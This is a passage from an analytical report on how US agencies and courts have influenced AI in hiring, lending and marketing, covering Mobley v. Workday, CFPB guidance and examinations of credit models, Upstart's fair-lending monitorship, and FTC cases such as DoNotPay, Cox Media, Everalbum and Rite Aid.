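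The four-fifths rule also had advantages that the EEOC's 2023 advice to look beyond it lacked. The rule had been in use for four decades when these vendors adopted it. Plaintiffs cited it in court, employers already used it to check their older tests, and an engineer could put its single number in a line of code. There is little public evidence that vendors changed their methods because of the EEOC's advice. New York City's audit law, which the city began to enforce in the summer of 2023, gave vendors another reason to keep calculating ratios of selection rates.

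### Tests that lawyers run

The most detailed account of a vendor's testing since 2023 comes from *Mobley v. Workday*, the lawsuit in which the EEOC filed a brief. The plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests on Candidate Skills Match. Workday replied that its lawyers had directed the tests so they could give legal advice, and that only the people who needed the results for that purpose had access.

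According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter by a firm that defends employers, the plaintiffs argued that regulation, not the lawyers, had dictated the parameters of the tests. If they were right, agency text was still shaping a major vendor's method. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler did not need to settle that question to rule, in May 2026, that attorney-client privilege protected the material. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that the company had not given the data to any regulator. District Judge Rita Lin upheld the order in June.

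Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentioned its bias testing. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. A Workday spokesperson also told Reuters, in the story Claims Journal carried, that the company tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The public therefore knows that Workday runs tests but not what they found or whether the company changed the software afterwards. HiredScore, a company that Workday acquired in 2024, had given its 2023 test data for a feature called Spotlight to an outside auditor. The plaintiffs argued that this disclosure also waived the privilege, but they lost.

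In response to the ruling, Maatman and colleagues advised companies that use AI in hiring to have lawyers direct their bias testing. The law firm Houston Harbaugh cautioned that routine compliance testing probably won't qualify for the privilege, and that a company may have to hand over the data if it cites favorable results in its defense. Testing in secret can still improve a product, because the lawyers can tell engineers about problems to fix. But an employer that asks its vendor the questions the EEOC suggested in 2023 may get only a fact sheet.

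### iTutorGroup and HireVue

The EEOC's $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup in 2023 is often described as the agency's first AI case, although the software allegedly only applied a fixed age cutoff. According to the EEOC's complaint, one applicant discovered the cutoff when she reapplied with a later birth date and otherwise identical details and the company offered her an interview. Applicants can't easily run that test on a model that weighs hundreds of features and gives no reason for a rejection.

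The settlement barred the company from rejecting tutors because of age or sex, and required it to adopt an anti-discrimination policy and train the people who hire. It also required the company to invite the rejected applicants to reapply if it resumed hiring tutors in the United States. The money benefited the people who received it, but the case is a poor test of the EEOC's advice on AI because the alleged rejections took place in 2020 and the EEOC sued a week before it published the 2022 document. The case shows that an explicit age cutoff in software is illegal, which employment lawyers already knew in 1990.

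HireVue, which sells video interview software, used to analyze applicants' faces as well as their words in some of its assessments. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the FTC that the company's practices were unfair and deceptive. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing faces. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that the visual data added little to its predictions, and its chief executive acknowledged that the remaining benefit was not worth the public concern.

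HireVue's change reaches the third grade, product change, but the FTC had sent no signal. A private group filed the complaint, and the FTC announced no case against HireVue. The company was also facing critical press coverage and a new Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews, which took effect in January 2020. If HireVue's account of its own research is accurate, the feature it gave up was worth very little to it. The complaint may have sped up that decision, but this case is not evidence that a complaint would persuade a vendor to withdraw a feature its customers valued.

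### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software and been rejected every time, once within 55 minutes. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's).

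Judge Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint but let him revise it. When Workday tried to have the new version dismissed as well, the EEOC intervened on Mobley's side with what Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency* described as apparently its first friend-of-the-court brief on AI bias. In the *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), the agency took no position on whether Mobley's allegations were true. It argued that, if they were, federal discrimination law could reach Workday in any of three ways:

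- as an employment agency, because it screens applicants and refers them to employers;
- as an indirect employer, because it controls access to jobs at other companies, like a hospital that a court had found could be liable for keeping a male nurse from patients who wanted to hire him;
- as an agent, because employers had handed over to it some of their own power to reject applicants.

In July 2024 Lin let the case continue on the agent theory and rejected the employment agency theory. The EEOC had cited its own nonbinding documents from 2022 and 2023 to support holding a developer liable as an agent. It is hard to say how much the documents influenced the ruling. Mobley had changed his complaint between the two rulings, and several federal appeals courts had already supported the agent theory, some in the 1980s. The EEOC noted that Workday accepted that an agent can be liable if an employer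 delegates traditional functions to it. Lin's rejection of the employment agency theory, which the EEOC had also supported, suggests that she did not simply defer to the EEOC.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a lenient standard at that stage, which required substantial allegations but not proof. Workday then argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute, and that the judge need not follow the EEOC's contrary reading after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. Lin rejected both arguments in March 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that the second argument failed because *Loper Bright* frees courts from having to defer to agencies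 but does not stop them from agreeing with one. Lin later refused to let Workday take the question straight to the appeals court, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July.

Claims Journal reports that Lin's June 2026 ruling on the disability claims allowed a claim that the software rejects people based on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their work history. The EEOC gave nearly the same example in 2022, in advice it no longer publishes. The plaintiffs' lawyers may have taken the example from that advice or thought of it independently.

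More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked Lin to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

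The evidence dispute shows how hard it is to apply even the four-fifths rule to software from outside the company. A plaintiff needs the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. Workday's customers hold those records, and Beeler refused to order Workday to produce them because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The data the plaintiffs did obtain did not include ages, so their expert did not analyze age. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on a challenged feature as from the 112 that had. That comparison would be strong evidence if it measured rejection rates among similar applicants, but it relies on declarations by the plaintiffs, who will mostly describe rejections because they are suing over them.

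### Whether private suits now carry the signal

Private plaintiffs have taken over part of the EEOC's role, but they can't easily bring as many cases as deterrence requires. The Reuters story in Claims Journal reported little litigation over employers' AI tools and cited experts who thought that many applicants don't know when an employer uses them. Inspections would solve that problem, but the EEOC didn't conduct them even before private plaintiffs took over part of its role. Suits are also slow. Mobley's will be more than four years old when Lin hears the motions on who may take part in it.

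Under the agent theory, a vendor is exposed to liability if it makes or shares in hiring decisions. This gives it a reason to present its product as mere information for a human recruiter, which may not help applicants. Workday says publicly that its tools do not make hiring decisions, and it told the court that customers can turn the features off or ignore them. Lin narrowed this defense in 2025 by reading the claim to cover software that takes part in a decision without issuing the final rejection. Still, a vendor can add a recruiter's click to the process much more easily than it can remove a disparity from its scores.

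Surveys suggest that employers worry about lawsuits but provide less evidence on whether they test for bias. The law firm Littler surveyed more than 330 executives for its *AI C-Suite Survey Report* (2024). Nearly 85% were concerned about litigation over AI in human resources, and 73% said that regulatory uncertainty had led their organizations to reduce their use of it. If accurate, the second figure shows a change in how companies use AI, which is stronger evidence than worry. But the executives were describing their own companies to a firm that sells employment advice, and "regulatory uncertainty" could refer to the EEOC, a state legislature or a court.

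Figures on how widely employers use hiring software make such a retreat harder to believe. Reuters cited many surveys in which more than 80% of US employers used AI in hiring. The Society for Human Resource Management surveyed more than 2,000 human resources professionals in early 2024 and found that only about one in four organizations used AI for any human resources task. The difference probably reflects who answered and what they counted as AI. With estimates this far apart, a survey could easily miss a modest effect of the EEOC's documents or show an effect that did not occur.

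Lawyers' advice is more concrete evidence of what the Workday suit has changed so far. In August 2026 the firm CDF Labor Law (2026) cited Beeler's ruling in advising employers to pay close attention to vendor contracts. Workday had avoided having to produce its customers' records because of contract terms on who owns applicant data, where the vendor stores it and when the vendor may disclose it.

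## Credit models and CFPB guidance backed by examinations

The CFPB advised lenders about credit models much as the EEOC advised employers about hiring software. The EEOC had no routine way to inspect that software, but the CFPB could send examiners to look at lenders' models and test results. Lending is therefore the best place to see what guidance does when the agency that issued it can also inspect the models.

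### The reasons a lender must give

The duty to give specific reasons in an adverse action notice also covers closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, a lender that writes only that the applicant's score was too low has not complied. It need not explain why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must name the factor even if its link to repayment is unclear. The official commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The requirement is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help customers correct mistakes or improve their credit.

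*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers models so complex that the lender can't identify its reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defense. An endnote on software that explains a model's decisions after the fact had the most direct consequences for engineers. The CFPB wrote that these explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

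The CFPB's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In its September 2023 circular, the agency told lenders that if the model had used a reason not on the list, they should edit the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason, rather than tick the nearest one.

Suppose an auto lender approves anyone who scores at least 640. A typical approved applicant scores 680, and one applicant scores 600. The model subtracts 30 points for her occupation and 50 because she has high card balances and has also recently applied for other credit. Neither of those last two traits alone would lower her score. The lender's software has to turn the 80-point difference into reasons for denying her, and it could do so in several ways.

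| Way of assigning the points | Occupation | High balances | Recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the joint penalty equally | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Start from this applicant and correct one trait at a time | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Start from the typical applicant and add one trait at a time | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Occupation is the main reason if the software splits the penalty equally, but the weakest if it corrects one trait at a time. If the software adds one trait at a time, occupation is the only reason, and a notice based on that calculation would mislead the applicant. Paying off her cards would raise her score to 650 and get her the loan, while changing her occupation would raise it only to 630.

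In 2022 the CFPB left the choice of method to lenders, but expected them to check that their method identified the factors behind a decision, and to stop using the model if no method could. The 2023 circular covers the next step, putting the reason into words. A lender that reported "occupation" as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably break the law, since the CFPB gave almost exactly this example of a violation. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to name the type of business or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

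The day after the 2022 circular, Orrick published a familiar kind of response, the law firm alert *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022). When the bureau repeated in January 2025 that the law has no exception for advanced technology, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) remarked that, as far as its writers knew, no company had ever suggested such an exception.

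In *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report on recent examinations, the CFPB described auto lenders whose models used, in some cases, more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not validated the process that picked the reasons given in notices to refused customers. Examiners told them to test it, and the lenders updated their policies and sent in reports on their validation work. The bureau had given the same direction in 2023, a year after it published the endnote in its 2022 circular, so the circular had evidently not persuaded every lender to do this work unprompted. Examiners were still reviewing the lenders' reports when the bureau published its findings, so the findings do not show whether the tests uncovered wrong reasons or led to different notices. The CFPB withdrew the circular four months later.

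### What examiners add

The CFPB cannot examine every lender each year, so it chooses which ones to examine based on risk. It considers complaints, whistleblower tips, a lender's past record and mortgage data. Examiners who find a problem can issue a "Matter Requiring Attention", a written direction to fix it, and check later whether the lender did. An unresolved problem can become an enforcement case.

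Most of the CFPB's contact with lenders is not public. According to its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024), the bureau began 28 fair lending examinations or targeted reviews in 2023 and referred 18 matters to the Justice Department. It announced two public enforcement actions under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that year.

*The Fair Lending Model*, an interview study by Black and colleagues, is the best account of what this contact achieves. They approached more than 100 practitioners and interviewed 35, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Everyone interviewed at a covered institution described a dedicated fair lending unit, and almost all of them believed that their employer had to test its models.

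Lenders rate their models by risk, and models that approve or price loans get the closest review. Staff check whether each input could stand in for race or another protected trait, and some firms sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Lenders then measure disparate impact in the riskiest models, for example by comparing approval rates between groups.

Testing practices varied widely. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predictions with past default rates and rated the model low risk if it did not widen the historical gap between groups. At another lawyer's firm, staff often ran no statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because they were not sure what they would change. A participant who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer doubted they had seen any two institutions test in exactly the same way.

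Interviewees attributed this work mainly to examinations rather than private lawsuits. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," one lawyer said, explaining why regulators worried the institution more than litigation did. The lawyer's team documented its search for fairer models largely to avoid an unpleasant examination. A vendor who knew the insurance industry, where regular bias testing was not required, had not seen insurers do it. Another lawyer pointed out that testing without a legal mandate can add to a firm's legal risk. Public cases against other lenders also helped. One lawyer recalled a fair lending team that cited each new settlement to colleagues as a reason to raise their own standards. This is general deterrence, but it depended on the company already employing people whose job was to read the settlements.

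### A white paper that became standard practice

Black and colleagues also found a case in which a nonbinding document shaped practice across the industry. Lenders need to know applicants' race to compare approval rates by race, but outside mortgages, Regulation B generally forbids them to ask. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) notes that lenders may collect the information voluntarily to test themselves, but that very few do. It cites a former FTC commissioner's suggestion that lenders fear the data would support claims of bias.

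In 2014 a CFPB white paper described a way around the problem, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2 out of 1.8, or two thirds. Lenders add up these probabilities over thousands of applicants.

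Many lenders took the paper as tacit permission and adopted the method. The paper influenced lenders in a way the 2023 joint statement could not, because it gave engineers a procedure they could run and lawyers had reason to think examiners would accept it. But once the method was accepted, lenders had less reason to ask customers for their actual race. An engineer also told Black and colleagues that firms took little interest in testing for traits other than race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with what firms already did.

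### The search for a less discriminatory model

As in hiring, a lender's business justification for a disparity fails if another model would meet the same need with less disparity. Lenders call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, and they search for one in very different ways.

Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove a single input, retrain the model and see whether the gap between groups narrows. The method takes few resources but was designed for simple models. When a model has hundreds of inputs, the remaining ones often carry the same information as the one removed, and many interviewees who used the method thought it no longer worked. A few firms instead built thousands of versions of a model and picked the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

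CFPB examiners began searching for less discriminatory credit models themselves. At some credit card lenders, they found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants and concluded that the lenders' scoring models accounted for part of the gap. They then used free, publicly available software to build alternative models, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. The CFPB reported that for most of the models reviewed, the examiners found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully and predict about as well as the originals.

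That is a much stronger prompt than a circular, since a lender can hardly maintain that no fairer model exists after an examiner has built a candidate. The examiners ordered the card lenders to:

- write down the business need each model serves, and the benchmark for judging whether it does;
- search for alternatives with methods suited to the complexity of the model;
- record how each alternative affected accuracy, and why they chose the model they did.

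Examiners objected that auto lenders had kept any input that seemed to add accuracy without measuring how much it added, even when the lenders' own analysis linked the input to a protected trait.

The card lenders had begun to develop search processes by January 2025, and the auto lenders had proposed new policies. The CFPB did not report that any lender had put a fairer model into use. It also published no figures for the disparities or for the accuracy of its alternatives, so outsiders cannot check how good the alternatives were.

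Lenders that had not been through such an examination learned late that the bureau expected them to search for alternatives. The bureau was already asking card lenders in 2023 whether they had done so, but a speaker on *The FinReg Frontier*, a podcast from the law firm Troutman, said the first official statement of the expectation came in a later comment letter. The detailed report followed on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025, and Regulation B no longer includes the legal theory behind it.

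### Who decides whether to use the fairer model

Finding a fairer model does not oblige a lender to adopt it. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the fair lending team only advises, and that an executive can reject the fairer model as too costly and accept the legal risk. The usual argument against switching is about accuracy. According to one vendor, if the current model scored 0.50 on a common measure of how well it separates borrowers who default from those who repay, some modelers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49. The vendor found this inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it.

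Fear of violating disparate treatment law makes the search harder. That law bars lenders from basing decisions on race, and many firms conclude that the people who build a model must never see racial data. A separate team tests the model and sends it back. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the analysis that had found the problem. Another cited this separation as one reason for leaving a company. One lender compromised by giving modelers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. It limited how often they could use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the hidden data.

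The lack of clear standards let some firms try better methods that a detailed rule might have ruled out, and let others do very little. Several interviewees described a memo that lenders prepare for regulators when a model they want to launch shows a disparity. It lists the tests they ran, the alternatives they considered and their reasons for rejecting them. At some firms, the memo replaced the search for alternatives. The participant who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of looking for alternatives. A former regulator knew of several companies that would accept no loss of accuracy.

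Several interviewees wanted the CFPB to specify how much accuracy loss is acceptable. A number would make it harder to reject a fairer model over a trivial difference in accuracy. But the four-fifths rule suggests that firms might aim for the number and stop there.

### Upstart and permission in advance

The CFPB has also tried reassuring companies with no-action letters, in which an agency's staff state that they do not intend to pursue a company over particular conduct. It issued its first in September 2017 to Upstart, which runs a lending platform that banks use. Upstart's model considered applicants' education and job history as well as their credit scores and income. The letter covered the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in it staff stated only that they had no present intention of recommending action.

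In return, Upstart agreed to report on its applications, its lending decisions and how it managed risks to consumers. It also had to compare its model with a hypothetical conventional one that used only traditional data and no machine learning. In 2019 the bureau published the results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the conventional model, at interest rates that were 16% lower on average. The bureau noted that Upstart had supplied these figures and that the bureau's staff had not replicated them. When Upstart announced the same figures to customers, it introduced them with the words "According to the CFPB".

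Upstart still faced criticism after receiving the letter. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study concluding that lenders like Upstart charged otherwise similar borrowers more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the finding. Democratic senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund joined the advocacy group in pressing it to change. That December, Upstart and the two groups agreed to let a civil rights law firm test the model as an independent monitor.

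Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), documents changes to the product. Before the monitoring began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted for the lower average incomes at colleges where one minority group predominates. If a college's graduates earned 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The CFPB issued a second no-action letter in November 2020, so its review may have contributed, but the public pressure came from advocates and senators.

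The monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, but it found that Upstart approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates. Upstart's earlier tests for the CFPB had shown no disparity that needed further analysis. Both findings can be true because Upstart tested whether its model produced wider gaps than a conventional one, while the monitor tested whether there was any gap, and they tested the model at different times. A company that negotiates the terms of its own permission has an incentive to choose the comparison that is easier to pass.

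Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It agreed to test before every model update and to look for alternatives whenever one group's approval rate fell below 90% of another's, a stricter trigger than the four-fifths rule. It reserved its newest technique for finding them for ratios below 80%, citing cost.

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. If the current model's accuracy score is 80, with a margin of error from 79 to 81, the monitor would accept a fairer model that scores 79.5 because that score falls inside the range. Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly. Because both models score the same borrowers, that difference can be measured quite precisely even when each score is uncertain, and Upstart would reject an alternative that was reliably half a point worse. The monitor conceded that a court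 might side with Upstart, but warned that if lenders insist on exactly equal accuracy, they may "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model.

By then Upstart had given up its no-action letter. In April 2022 it told the CFPB that it planned to add a large number of variables to its model, and the bureau asked for more time to review them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) recounts that Upstart then asked to end the letter early so that it could respond quickly to the market. The bureau ended the letter in June. According to Banking Dive, it had called its no-action policy ineffective a month earlier. Upstart evidently valued quick changes to its model more than protection from a regulator that wanted to inspect them first. Its agreement with the advocates, which did not give the CFPB a veto over updates, lasted until March 2024.

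### Gaps in the evidence

The people Black and colleagues interviewed had reason to describe their programs favorably, though many were scathing. None worked for a smaller institution or a state regulator, so the study cannot show whether a small lender that rarely sees an examiner does any testing. The interviewees' view that examinations mattered most is informed, but the study did not check it by comparison with lenders that were subject to the same law but had no examiners.

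The CFPB's own reports are hard to use as a check because examinations are confidential. To hide lenders' identities, the bureau writes "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one. Outsiders cannot count how many lenders changed a model or compare them with lenders the bureau did not examine. Black and colleagues point out that secrecy lets examiners and lenders talk more openly, but can also preserve weak methods that the industry prefers.

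Credit score vendors, which fair lending law does not reach, are the largest gap. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had yet successfully challenged credit scores for disparate impact. The lawyer whose firm often skipped statistical tests did so for models built on this kind of data. A disparity from a purchased score may therefore remain even after a lender has searched hard for alternatives to its own model.

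## FTC cases and orders against AI companies

The FTC Act covers nearly every company that sells software, including credit score vendors, but the FTC enforces it through a few public cases rather than inspections. Most of its AI cases are about what a company claimed about its product. A smaller number are about the system itself, and in those the FTC has made companies destroy models or stop using them.

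### Operation AI Comply and the cases that followed

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against companies that sold ready-made online shops. Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open storefronts on sites such as Amazon and promised that AI tools would make them profitable. The FTC estimated that its customers lost at least $25 million. FBA Machine, formerly Passive Scaling, allegedly cost its customers more than $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and finished shops for as much as $35,000. Federal courts temporarily halted all three businesses and put them under receivers. The three companies used AI mostly as a sales pitch, and FTC staff called the cases "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The other two cases were against DoNotPay,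 which sold a "robot lawyer", and Rytr, whose writing tool could produce product reviews.

Over the next seven months the FTC pursued companies with more substantial technology. Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases* groups four of them: Evolv (security scanners), accessiBe (a tool to make websites accessible), IntelliVision (facial recognition), and Workado (a detector of AI-written text). IntelliVision had advertised its software as free of racial and gender bias, so the FTC could challenge that claim without having to prove discrimination. accessiBe had to pay $1 million, according to the FTC. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that its detector was 53% accurate on general text. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* explains that this was because the company had trained the detector almost entirely on academic writing.

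The FTC kept bringing these cases after the change of administration in January 2025. In August 2025 it sued Air AI over claims that the company's software agents could replace human employees. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI washing case* (2025) took the suit as a sign that the White House's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 program to remove obstacles to AI, would not stop enforcement. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases begun in 2025 that were "associated with AI washing", while DLA Piper (2026) counts three over deceptive AI marketing filed since April 2025.

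### The robot lawyer and the listening phone

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its website carried a quotation, attributed to the Los Angeles Times, that compared the service favorably with human lawyers. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper ran for young people. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident and got back a half-page demand letter. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, and it asked only for an email address.

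The FTC's main charge was that DoNotPay had no evidence for its claims. The company had never tested whether the service worked like a lawyer, and had never hired a lawyer to check its output. The software relied partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and none of its components had been trained on a comprehensive, current body of American law.

DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that the commissioners approved 5-0, according to the FTC. At $36 every two months, about 900 subscribers would pay that much in a year. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has reliable evidence, meaning objective tests that qualified people have run by methods their profession accepts. The order does not require DoNotPay to improve the chatbot, so the company can comply by selling the same software with more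 modest advertising.

Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, offered local businesses a service called Active Listening, claiming that an algorithm picked up relevant conversations from smart devices in real time and that the people it overheard had opted in. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, and that Cox and two smaller marketing firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a significant markup. The supposed consent, it said, was the terms of service that people accept when they install an app. The FTC added that a working version would also have been illegal, because nobody had properly agreed to it.

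Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms $25,000 each, all to compensate Cox's customers. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Cox bars it from misrepresenting its marketing services, its use of voice data, or people's consent. The FTC finalized the settlements in August 2026, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

| Duty | DoNotPay | Cox Media Group |
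|---|---|---|
| Payment | $193,000 | $880,000 |
| Notice to customers | Email to people who subscribed in 2021–2023 | None |
| Routine sworn compliance reports | One a year for four years | One, after a year |
| Period for creating records | 10 years | 20 years |
| Length of the order | 20 years | 20 years |

### How the FTC checks, and what it can collect

Both companies first had to give a copy of the order to their officers and relevant managers and collect signatures. Each must file sworn reports on how it is complying, and tell the FTC within 14 days if it merges or dissolves. It must keep a copy of every advertisement the order covers, the tests behind each claim, and any evidence that contradicts the claim. FTC staff can demand records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agree to it, and pose as customers. After Cox's single report, though, the FTC will mostly learn of problems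 from complaints or from inquiries it chooses to make.

The payments are small partly because the FTC can neither fine first violations of Section 5 nor use injunctions to recover customers' money. It can still seek refunds by a slower route, but it must win a case before the agency and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that settles a Section 5 case therefore pays whatever it is willing to pay to avoid that process. Sellers of business opportunities must also obey a specific FTC rule, and if they break it, the agency can go straight to court for refunds. This, along with the size of the losses, may help explain why schemes selling online shops made up so much of the sweep.

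Once an FTC order is final, each violation of it can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. If Cox ran a hundred false advertisements in breach of its order and a court counted each one separately, the total could exceed $5.3 million. If the FTC goes to court over a breach, the order's 20-year term starts again.

### Deleting a model

Orders about advertising don't require changes to the software, but when a company has built a model from data it had no right to use, the FTC can demand that it destroy the model as well as the data. A company that deleted only the data would keep what it had learned from them. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement* calls this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after the legal term for giving up illegal profits.

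Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it had switched on face recognition for most users by default, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software for sale to other businesses. The 2021 order had three steps:

- delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts;
- delete the face embeddings, the strings of numbers a system uses to recognize a face, of users who had not expressly consented;
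- delete any model or algorithm the company had developed, even in part, with photos or videos it had obtained this way.

Everalbum had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had finished each step the order required. This is a weak check because a model's internal numbers aren't labeled with the photos that shaped them, and an outsider would struggle to tell a newly trained model from a lightly altered old one. The order may also have affected the company less than it seems. Everalbum had shut down its Ever app in 2020, and the company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model built without Ever users' photos.

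The second order, from 2022, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children from WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. WW and Kurbo had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them, and pay a $1.5 million penalty. The children's privacy statute allows such a penalty for a first violation.

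Orders to delete a model change products more directly than any order on advertising, because the company no longer has the model. They could also deter developers far more than a payment of a few hundred thousand dollars, because a company that had mixed disputed data into one huge training run might have to repeat the whole run. But both companies, a photo app and a diet app, settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC could force a company to delete its model if it refused. A developer whose whole business is one model would also be much harder to push into a settlement.

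### Rite Aid's cameras

Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. Employees added pictures to a database, many of them poor security camera images, and got an alert when someone entering a store seemed to match one. They then followed customers, told them to leave or called the police. In December 2023, the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in largely Black and Asian neighborhoods. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, trained staff properly or tracked the errors.

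The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that held them to do the same. If it used a similar system again, it would have to test for errors first, tell customers when it added them to a database, and drop the system if it could not control the risks. An independent assessor would review its data security, and its chief executive would certify compliance every year.

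Rite Aid said it had stopped using the cameras more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. Reuters had reported on them in July 2020. The order therefore prevented Rite Aid from resuming use of the system but did not cause it to stop, and press coverage is a more likely cause. Rite Aid then went through bankruptcy and closed its last stores in 2025, so there is no way to know what it would have done when the ban expired.

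The Rite Aid case is best judged by its effect on other retailers, which is hard to observe. Few places besides New York City require shops to disclose that they scan faces, so nobody can readily compare how many used face scanning before and after December 2023. A retailer that dropped the technology might also have been responding to the Illinois law that lets people sue over the collection of their face data. The FTC's August 2026 statement against disparate-impact claims makes the allegation about neighborhoods harder to repeat, but the charge that Rite Aid failed to test its system does not depend on disparate impact.

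### Rytr and the fake reviews

In the Rytr case, the FTC accused a developer over what its customers might do with its tool. Rytr sold a writing assistant for $9 or $29 a month, with 43 "use cases" that included emails, story plots and "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, someone who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got back an enthusiastic review from an owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a month.

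The FTC charged that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, under a doctrine that makes a company liable for equipping others to deceive. It also charged that offering the review-writing feature was an unfair practice, because the feature's only likely use was to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled without paying anything and agreed not to sell any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. It had already withdrawn the feature when the FTC announced the case, most likely because of the investigation.

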